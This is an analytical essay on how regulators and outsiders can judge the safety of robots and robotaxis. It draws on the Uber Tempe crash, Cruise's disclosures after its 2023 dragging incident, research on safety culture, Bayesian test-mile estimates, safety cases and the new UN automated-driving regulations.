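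Learning from failures will be harder, partly because few robot companies record them as thoroughly as Waymo does. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) covers ten months of tests of a disinfection robot built by Kelo, a start-up with 20 software developers. The robot's ultraviolet lamps could harm people, so it had to detect anyone nearby and switch the lamps off. The engineers had built a tool to link each test to known risks and software faults, but they used it only occasionally because filling it in took too long. They had more than 1,600 recordings but only 16 incident reports. That was in 2022, and a large humanoid company can afford much better records. Even so, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in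 this respect. iMerit sells data services, so Cass benefits if the gap looks wide.

Simulation is harder to apply to home robots than to cars. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how testers can use importance sampling to put an upper limit on how often a robot would fail in normal use. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, reports that the method worked well for a simulated car following another and a simulated drone. The limit holds only if the testers know what normal use involves. Road engineers have decades of traffic recordings, but nobody has a comparable record of toddlers, pets and clutter in kitchens.

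The comparison with human drivers is the hardest part of assessing robotaxis to reproduce for other robots. Robotaxis have federal crash reports and a human crash rate per mile, but no similar national system records collisions with pavement robots or the hours that humanoids spend near people. There is also no licensed human to use as a reference, because people don't have to pass a test for tasks such as carrying laundry downstairs. American employers must keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, but Mondaq's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can't Ignore With Humanoid Robots* leaves open whether the employer, the manufacturer or the installer would be responsible for an injury.

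A factory could judge a robot by whether it prevents more injuries than it causes. Robots can take over lifting, which hurts workers' backs, and can replace people near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. This standard, called a positive risk balance, therefore makes sense in factories and might justify some residual danger. But folding laundry injures hardly anyone, so a home robot that seriously hurt one person a year in 10,000 homes would probably do more harm than the chore it took over.

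The best test for home robots is the order of priorities in the Machinery Regulation, under which a designer removes a hazard where possible before trying to control it. A robot with a low wheeled base can't fall over and crush a child if its weight sits low enough. A legged robot can climb stairs, which may matter a great deal to someone who can't, but in a flat with level floors it adds an unnecessary risk that the robot will fall.

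## What is safety culture, and does it prevent accidents?

Designers can make a home robot light and slow, but a useful robotaxi is heavy and fast enough to kill someone. The public's safety therefore depends partly on the developer's safety culture, which is the set of habits behind choices such as whether engineers look for problems and whether managers will delay a launch over a fault.

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in their report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. It spread quickly, although nobody had defined it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4, defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that "as an overriding priority" nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve. The IAEA later dropped the restriction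 to nuclear plants, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows. There is still no agreed definition, and RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide for British railways, lists several, including "the way we do things around here".

The advisers thought good procedures were essential but not enough if people followed them mechanically. They expected every company to respond "But this is what we do already", so they described visible signs of a good culture. For instance, bonuses should depend on safety as well as output, and managers should not punish mistakes so harshly that people hide them.

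The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into four parts in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a reporting culture, people admit errors and near misses. They will do so only in a just culture, which punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. A flexible culture lets the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank, and a learning culture acts on those reports.

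A safety culture can also decay without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke up in 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each shuttle returned safely, so engineers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A robotaxi company that sees its cars enter closed lanes a dozen times without hurting anybody could easily make the same mistake.

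A safety management system is the written counterpart of a safety culture. It sets out who is responsible for safety and how the organisation assesses risks, checks that its precautions work, and trains staff. IAEA's *INSAG 15* (2014) describes such systems as essential, but winning the workforce's commitment as equally important. A company can have either without the other. Uber's self-driving unit had a written policy of testing its safety drivers for drugs, but it never tested the driver whose car killed Elaine Herzberg, even after the crash.

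### Six seconds in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes that crash in detail. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away.

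| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and driving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
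| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the car planned to slow gradually |

Every time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

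Uber added the one-second delay because the software often raised false alarms, and the company didn't want its cars to brake hard unnecessarily. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The safety driver was supposed to handle such emergencies, but the software didn't warn her until the delay was over.

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If braking had built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic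 Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian's average risk of death is about 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

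That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until the previous autumn, a second employee would have been in the car. Uber had removed that person so that it could run more cars, although other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

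Each of these decisions had a reason and rested on the assumption that some other protection would work. Nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety.

### What more testing would have found

A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road would probably have exposed the tracking fault, and was a much better way to find it than more driving on the same route. Uber's cars had already travelled that route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. The company knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its safety drivers had met them and their training covered the hazard, but the company had not made its software allow for it.

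Uber's engineers already knew about the braking delay and the disabled Volvo system because they had chosen both, but tests could have shown them the consequences. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, arranged for its own system and Volvo's to share the brakes, and removed the delay. When it resumed testing nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, it reported no increase in false alarms.

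More test miles could have made the safety driver's inattention worse, because people watch a machine less carefully when it fails less often. Supervisors would have noticed her inattention if they had watched the video. A camera faced her throughout, but supervisors usually checked recordings only after someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. If she looked down as much on other trips, a supervisor who checked ten random moments of her footage would have had a 98% chance of seeing her with her eyes off the road at least once. She had driven the route 73 times, and at the end of 2017 Uber gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

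An outsider could have discovered that the unit lacked a safety plan by asking to see one, which no amount of driving would have revealed. Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller also emailed executives to warn them about frequent collisions and poorly trained safety drivers, as The Information reported later that year.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed poor risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The link from poor supervision to a driver watching television is convincing. The effect of the wider culture is harder to judge, because investigators examined a company whose car had already killed someone and did not look for companies with equally weak cultures and no crash, which may well have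 existed.

Uber then hired experienced safety managers, put a second person back in each car and began building a safety management system that it expected to complete by 2024. It sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, so nobody learned whether the completed system would have worked.

### What Cruise told the regulators

In 2018, Cruise looked more careful than Uber because it kept two people in each test car. By 2023, it was running cars with nobody in them. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

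Cruise published the technical explanation from the engineering firm Exponent. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A staged collision with a dummy might have exposed both faults. Neither fault is much evidence about the company's culture, since careful engineers can also overlook a rare kind of crash.

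Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). By the morning of 3 October, the day after the crash, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV that day without mentioning the dragging. It planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let regulators ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, but nobody told them what it showed.

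NHTSA received the full video within hours, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise. But the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, and Cruise did not correct its account to them after it knew more. Its leaders were preoccupied with showing that the human driver had caused the accident, which was true but incomplete.

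Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise paid for the review (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, was also a client of Quinn Emanuel. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their remit did not include assessing whether the cars were safe.

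In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which casts doubt on the favourable finding about intent. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over crash reports that left out the dragging, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission.

Those penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on the business. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then stopped driving nationwide. Its chief executive left, General Motors replaced most of the other managers, and Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

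### Why a hidden failure spoils the count

Monitoring after release works only if failures reach the people who count them. For example, 30,000 passes of closed freeway lanes with no reported entries support an upper limit of 1 entry in 10,000 passes only if the company would have reported every entry. If it reports only a share q of its failures, the limit becomes 3/(q × number of passes), so a regulator must know q to calculate it. The limit rises to 1 in 5,000 if the company reports half of its failures, and to 1 in 1,000 if it reports a tenth.

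The missing cases are also probably not a random sample, because a company has the most reason to hide its worst mistakes. Cruise's omission hid the car's dangerous error and made the car seem merely unlucky. Every car running the same software could have made that error, and those cars stayed on the road for another three weeks. Fuller briefings might have gotten them off the road sooner, though NHTSA had the video almost from the start.

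Underreporting injuries can make a company with a poor safety culture look safer than one with a good culture. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared 38 American construction contractors' official injury reports with medical records. Companies whose staff rated safety poorly failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at companies with good ratings. If a company of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the first would report 19 and the second 53, so the company with the worse culture would appear nearly three times as safe.

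INSAG-4's warning about punishment applies to regulators too. If they punish every crash severely, companies have more reason to hide crashes. Regulators can reduce that incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported failure.

### Do better cultures mean fewer injuries?

Accident investigations can't show how often a poor culture leads to harm, so researchers have also surveyed large numbers of workplaces. They usually measure safety climate, which is what employees say in questionnaires about how their employer treats safety. They then compare the answers with injuries.

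Michael Christian and colleagues combined many such studies in *Workplace Safety* (2009). When they averaged the answers of people who worked together, the correlation between a good climate and injuries was about −0.4, where 0 means no relationship and −1 is the strongest possible link between a better climate and fewer injuries. For individual employees' answers, the correlation was much weaker, around −0.14.

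If both safety climate and injury records follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.4 means that a work group with a better-than-average climate has about a 63% chance of a better-than-average injury record. At a correlation of −0.14, the chance is about 54%, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Climate therefore predicts injuries only modestly, and it is a poor way to identify which group will have an accident.

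Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Safety at Work* (2011), which covered 203 samples and more than 186,000 people. A supportive environment, which included safety climate, was the working condition that most consistently helped explain safety outcomes. It mattered in every industry studied, although the hazards that mattered varied by industry.

Injuries may also cause a poor safety climate, because people who have just seen a colleague hurt are likely to think less of their employer's attitude to safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues tested this in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. They also found that some questionnaires exaggerated the relationship between climate and injuries because they included questions about other things.

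An experiment is better evidence that changing a culture can prevent harm. Each week, Dov Zohar (2002) told one group of supervisors how often they talked to their workers about safety, based on interviews with those workers. The supervisors' managers saw the results too. The supervisors began to discuss safety more, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. Comparison teams, whose supervisors got no feedback, did not change. This is encouraging, but the injuries were minor and were to the workers themselves.

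The people a robotaxi might kill are mostly not the company's employees, so a developer could have an excellent record on office falls and warehouse injuries while releasing dangerous software. The oil company BP misread a similar record before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe.

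Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the feared event is a failure of the plant. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared staff surveys from 63 American nuclear sites with measures of how safely the sites operated. Sites with better survey results tended to perform better at the time, but the evidence that the results predicted later performance was weaker. The performance measures mostly covered minor events such as unplanned shutdowns, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for this kind of statistical comparison.

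There are too few self-driving car developers for a similar study. Even if the correlation of −0.4 held for them, a researcher would need about 47 companies with reliable crash records to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation were −0.14, the researcher would need nearly 400. So the case for safety culture in this industry has to rely on evidence from other industries and on the mechanism seen in Tempe, where nobody reviewed the recordings of the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road.

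### Looking from outside

A company's statements about its safety culture are nearly worthless as evidence, because a careless company can make them as easily as a careful one. Koopman's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2023) lists "Safety is our #1 priority" among the industry's talking points. Koopman wants companies to have a good safety culture so that they deal fairly when deciding whether to release their cars, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

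Staff surveys are more informative, and the IAEA has developed a model of a good culture that organisations can use to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. But a survey works best when nothing depends on the result. If a permit depended on it, managers could coach their staff, and employees with shares in the company would have a reason to give favourable answers.

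According to nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, Edgar Schein, who studied organisations at MIT, recommended looking for conflicts between what a company says and what it does. Uber's records contained one. Using a phone while operating a test car was officially a critical offence that led to dismissal, but of the 18 safety drivers Uber caught breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Leniency can be part of a just culture if it encourages people to report themselves, and some of the retrained drivers may have had good excuses. Still, finding 18 cases in a few spot checks should have prompted Uber to check every driver.

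An outsider could ask how a company learns of its mistakes. Internal reporting probably works if the company's own engineers find most of them, but probably doesn't if the company keeps hearing about them from television stations and school bus cameras. The outsider could also measure how quickly the company limits its service after the first sign of danger. Waymo's recent record on this is mixed. It restricted its cars the same day one drove into a flood in San Antonio, but it refused Austin's request to stop driving during school bus hours.

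Employees may know more than any of these records show. An inspector could interview them privately and ask about the last few times someone objected to a release and what happened next. Such objections sometimes become public through court cases, as in Robert Gruendel's disputed lawsuit against Figure. A dismissed employee has reasons to be angry, so an outsider needs documents as well as testimony. The fullest public accounts of a robotaxi developer's culture are still those on Uber and Cruise, and both came after one of the company's cars had hit someone.

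Random checks of recordings would be harder for a company to stage. An inspector could randomly sample the answers that remote assistance staff give to cars and compare each with the video. This could catch errors like the wrong answer from Michigan about a school bus. If one answer in 200 were wrong, a sample of 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. Finding an error would help the inspector assess the remote assistance service. To assess the safety culture, the inspector would then ask whether the company had already found that error and what it had done about it.

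## Can evidence about the developer replace evidence about the machine?

Aviation regulators approve flight software largely on how its developer worked, and a regulator might judge a self-driving car partly by its developer too.

The best argument for substituting evidence about the developer is that each software update weakens the mileage record as evidence, while much the same engineers and managers produce every version. They also choose the tests and decide whether to keep the cars on the road when something unexpected happens. A company can't test for a hazard nobody has thought of, but a good company will notice it sooner than a bad one. Test results also depend on the honesty of whoever reports them, as regulators learned from Cruise.

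Koopman and Wagner turned these points into a release rule in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They accept that a company will have too little injury data to be sure its cars are safe when it releases them. Under this rule, the company could still release them after a feasible amount of testing if it had engineered them rigorously, had a strong safety culture and was committed to learning from the cars in service. It would need less confidence at release but would have to meet stricter requirements for monitoring safety performance indicators afterwards.

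Under this bargain, the company can charge fares from the day of release, but the public finds out only later whether it will keep its promise to act on bad news. The points system Koopman suggests for robotaxi companies would make that promise more binding.

### Turning trust into miles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how much prior confidence in a car can reduce the number of test miles needed. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a degree of confidence and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Normally, before testing begins, the assessor has to say how likely every possible death rate is. Assessors can rarely justify so much detail, so they choose a convenient curve, which may contain unintended optimistic assumptions.

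Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the main example, the assessor says only that they are 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The team's theorem then fills in the rest of the assessor's beliefs in the way least favourable to the car.

If nobody dies in testing, the least favourable case has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal, or it is very slightly more deadly than human drivers. A much deadlier car would be less of a worry here, because it would probably have killed someone during the test and revealed itself. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is therefore no lower than

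θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

where θ is the starting confidence, ε is the death rate the developer was aiming for, and p is the human rate, for which the team used RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Under the formula, every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds in the car's favour. An assessor who starts 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. That takes slightly more than one doubling, or 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the figure for an assessor who starts 10% confident. The other rows below use the same formula.

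| Confidence before road testing that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 1% | 699 million |

In the top row, evidence about the developer completely replaces testing, because an assessor who is already 95% confident that the vehicle is safe enough needs no test miles. An assessor who thinks the chances are even needs about as many miles as RAND calculated, and a sceptic needs more.

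The goal can be less ambitious than a hundredfold improvement. The assessor would need 76 million miles if they started with 90% confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, and 137 million if they started with the same confidence that it is twice as safe.

The starting confidence may be undeserved, which is dangerous because most of the final 95% comes from it. The shortened test is weak evidence by itself, since a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without killing anyone. If the assessor should have started at 50%, the same clean record would justify only 68% confidence, and if the assessor should have started at 10%, it would justify 19%.

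A single death can also cancel the reduction in test miles. On the team's assumptions, the developer that started at 90% would then need about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with about 435 million in RAND's simpler test. The assessor had said only that the car was probably at least 100 times safer, which leaves open that it is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts very heavily against it. If the assessor had also ruled out a car better than its goal, the total would be about 500 million miles. Waymo's cars have already been in at least one fatal crash, so developers can't treat a death as a remote possibility.

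The method works better for machines whose failures are less serious. Zhao and colleagues give the example of robots that inspect offshore rigs, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. An assessor who was already 90% confident that a robot would fail no more than once per 10,000 miles would need fewer than 1,000 miles of testing without a failure to show that it met the standard. Without that prior confidence, the assessor would need about 3,000 miles by the usual calculation.

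### Earning the 90%

The team's main suggestion for justifying high initial confidence is a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check this subsystem by conventional methods, but the evidence they get is about how the car is built, and they have to inspect the car to get it.

The suggestion is promising for a failed computer or an obstacle directly ahead. It is less convincing for a flood or a school bus, because the subsystem would have to recognise them, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the main software changes the situations the safety subsystem must handle. They call the question of how to justify strong enough prior beliefs "an unsolved problem".

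A regulator could try to become 90% sure that a car meets the goal by checking how often the cars of other developers with similar practices had met it. To show with 95% confidence that such companies succeed at least 90% of the time, the regulator would need 29 of them, all successful, but there are only a handful of robotaxi companies. Checking that even one had achieved a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

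Evidence about safety culture falls far short of replacing test driving. In workplaces, a group with a better-than-average safety climate has about a 63% chance of a better-than-average injury record. Suppose, generously, that learning about a developer's good culture raised confidence in its car from 50% to 63%. That would usefully shorten the test, but only from 273 million miles to 224 million.

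Evidence of a bad safety culture can matter far more than evidence of a good one. If managers have hidden one serious failure, a regulator has reason to doubt their test results, mileage record and promises about monitoring. The regulator could reasonably refuse a permit on those grounds alone, even though a good culture is not enough to justify granting one.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

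A regulator usually has some evidence about the car and some about the company, and needs a way to combine them. A safety case does this by breaking a broad claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each and an argument for why the smaller claims are together enough to support the broad one.

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxis are acceptably safe around stopped school buses in Austin. A much simplified argument might look like this.

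| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus | Staged stops with a hired bus, and recordings from Austin in varied light and weather | A bus with an unfamiliar design |
| The car stays stopped until the stop arms fold away | Track tests and replays of recorded encounters | A software update that changes how the car predicts other road users |
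| Remote assistance staff can't send the car past the bus by mistake | A rule that two people must agree, and checks of their answers against video | Both people see the same unclear picture |
| The company finds and corrects any failure quickly | Reports from cameras on buses, and its record of restricting service | Managers delay a restriction to protect revenue |

The first two claims are mainly about the machine and the fourth is about the company, but they depend on each other. After a software update, the old track tests no longer fully support the second claim, and the public relies on the company to repeat them. However, correcting a fault quickly doesn't help the first child a car fails to notice, so the fourth claim can't replace the first.

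Splitting a claim can also make an argument look stronger than it is. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, there is only an 81% chance that all four are true.

The right-hand column follows a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires the developer to record reasons the argument might be wrong, known as defeaters, and either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. The developer must also replace vague claims with specific ones. "Acceptably safe", for instance, might become "fewer than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters with a stopped bus".

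*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars driven by end-to-end AI. The team, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve, divides a project into setting requirements, testing, and the period after release. It then examines each phase under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings make it harder to forget the staff who run the tests or the data used for training. The team hopes they will make a safety case complete, but developers could consider the "environment" heading and still not think of wet concrete. The paper also lists how to measure confidence and handle leftover doubts among the method's unsolved problems.

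UL 4600 gives developers more detailed prompts. Koopman, who led the drafting, included long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. The standard requires independent assessment but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for driving.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's method, which sorts hazards by whether they come from the car's design, its behaviour on the road, or the running of the service. Sorting hazards this way fits the company's experience, since the school bus violations involved both a software fault and a mistaken answer from a member of staff. The method also separately assesses how believable each piece of evidence is. But Waymo published a method, and an outsider needs the full argument and evidence to judge whether the company applied it well.

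### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence had accepted it and had also hired an independent adviser.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The probable cause of the fire was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. This danger had been part of the design for decades, and careful work on the safety case should have revealed it.

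Someone writing a safety case for a robotaxi with an excellent crash record still knows which conclusion their employer expects. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be dangerous instead.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Defeaters are another reply, because they make doubts a required part of the argument. They can also become paperwork if the developer lists only the doubts it can easily answer. It would be better for outsiders, such as the bus drivers and firefighters who deal with the cars, to write some of them.

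### Why the UN rules have no simple driving test

Governments have put safety cases and management systems at the centre of international vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN regulation, No. 185, as the law firm Bennett Jones reports in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation suits countries such as the United States and Canada, which write their own vehicle standards. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals.

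According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers an automated driving system (ADS) for its whole life. They must also test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. The safety case must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After release, they must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store data relevant to safety.

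Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. His remarks appear in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach makes sense because fixed tests can't cover every situation a vehicle may meet, and a developer who knows a test in advance can tune the software to pass it.

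Without a pass mark, two authorities can reach different conclusions about the same car. Under Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient one and use the approval elsewhere.

The rules leave some room for direct checks. The draft American regulators put out for comment in January let authorities run their own confirmatory tests. It also set some firm rules about behaviour, such as requiring a vehicle to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. That rule would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

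Countries have until the end of January 2027 to object to Regulation No. 185, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

Officials already plan to revise both texts. In October the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan might have helped San Francisco during its blackout. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules the start of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

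### American carmakers certify themselves

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. The law requires those standards to be objective and measurable. They cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none specifies how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA can investigate vehicles after they are sold and order a recall. In September 2026 it opened an audit query on Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals.

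Federal regulators already rely on the developer's judgment without requiring the evidence that might justify it. California and some other states require permits.

The UN vote doesn't change American law by itself. Each country in the agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of the global regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

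Carmakers supported the vote but had many objections to the draft. In comments to NHTSA, their American trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), argued that rules about a company's internal processes set no minimum level of safety for the car. This is correct, and it is the main weakness of judging the developer, because a company could follow every required process and still release a car that drives into floods.

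The Alliance would prefer measurable performance standards, but it quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for them don't yet exist. Until they do, it wants the agency to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure than the "careful and competent driver" standard it objects to. It also opposes making companies document the qualifications of individuals who work on simulation. If approval rests partly on trust in those people's work, a regulator has good reason to ask about their qualifications.

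In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Independent assessors would have reviewed participating companies' safety cases and safety management systems. A voluntary programme could give assessors useful practice, but companies with serious safety problems to hide would be the least likely to join.

Congress has been trying to write a law for much longer. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required companies to submit safety assessments, but the Senate did not pass it. In early 2026, House members took up a bill of the same name that would require developers to prepare a safety case. The value of that safety case would depend on whether anyone outside the company had to read it before the cars went on the road.

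### How good must the auditor be?

An audit can raise confidence in a developer only if bad developers usually fail it. Suppose half of the companies that apply for approval are ready, and an auditor passes 95% of those. If the auditor also passes 30% of the companies that aren't ready, a company that passes has a 76% chance of being ready. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, its vehicles would still need to drive about 166 million miles without a death. To justify the 90% starting confidence in their example, the auditor would have to pass no more than about one in ten of the unready companies.

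Nobody knows whether any auditor is that good. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft rules don't specify auditors' qualifications, and says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. The complaint is plausible because the subject is new and companies can usually pay experts more than a regulator can, though the Alliance's members would benefit from lighter checks. If the Alliance is right, the first approvals under the UN rules will deserve less trust than later ones.

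Regulators could measure auditors' skill by giving them safety cases with serious flaws planted in them. If an auditor caught the flaw in each of 29 cases, regulators could be 95% confident that the auditor misses fewer than about one in ten. The planted flaws would have to be as hard to find as real ones, so past recalls would be a good source.

A skilled auditor must also be free to fail a developer. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. American regulators had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. The House transportation committee's report on the crashes (2020) described conflicts of interest in this arrangement and found that Boeing had withheld information. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees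 who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Aviation is the best example of judging software by how its developers work, but even there this approach failed badly when the regulator was too close to the company.

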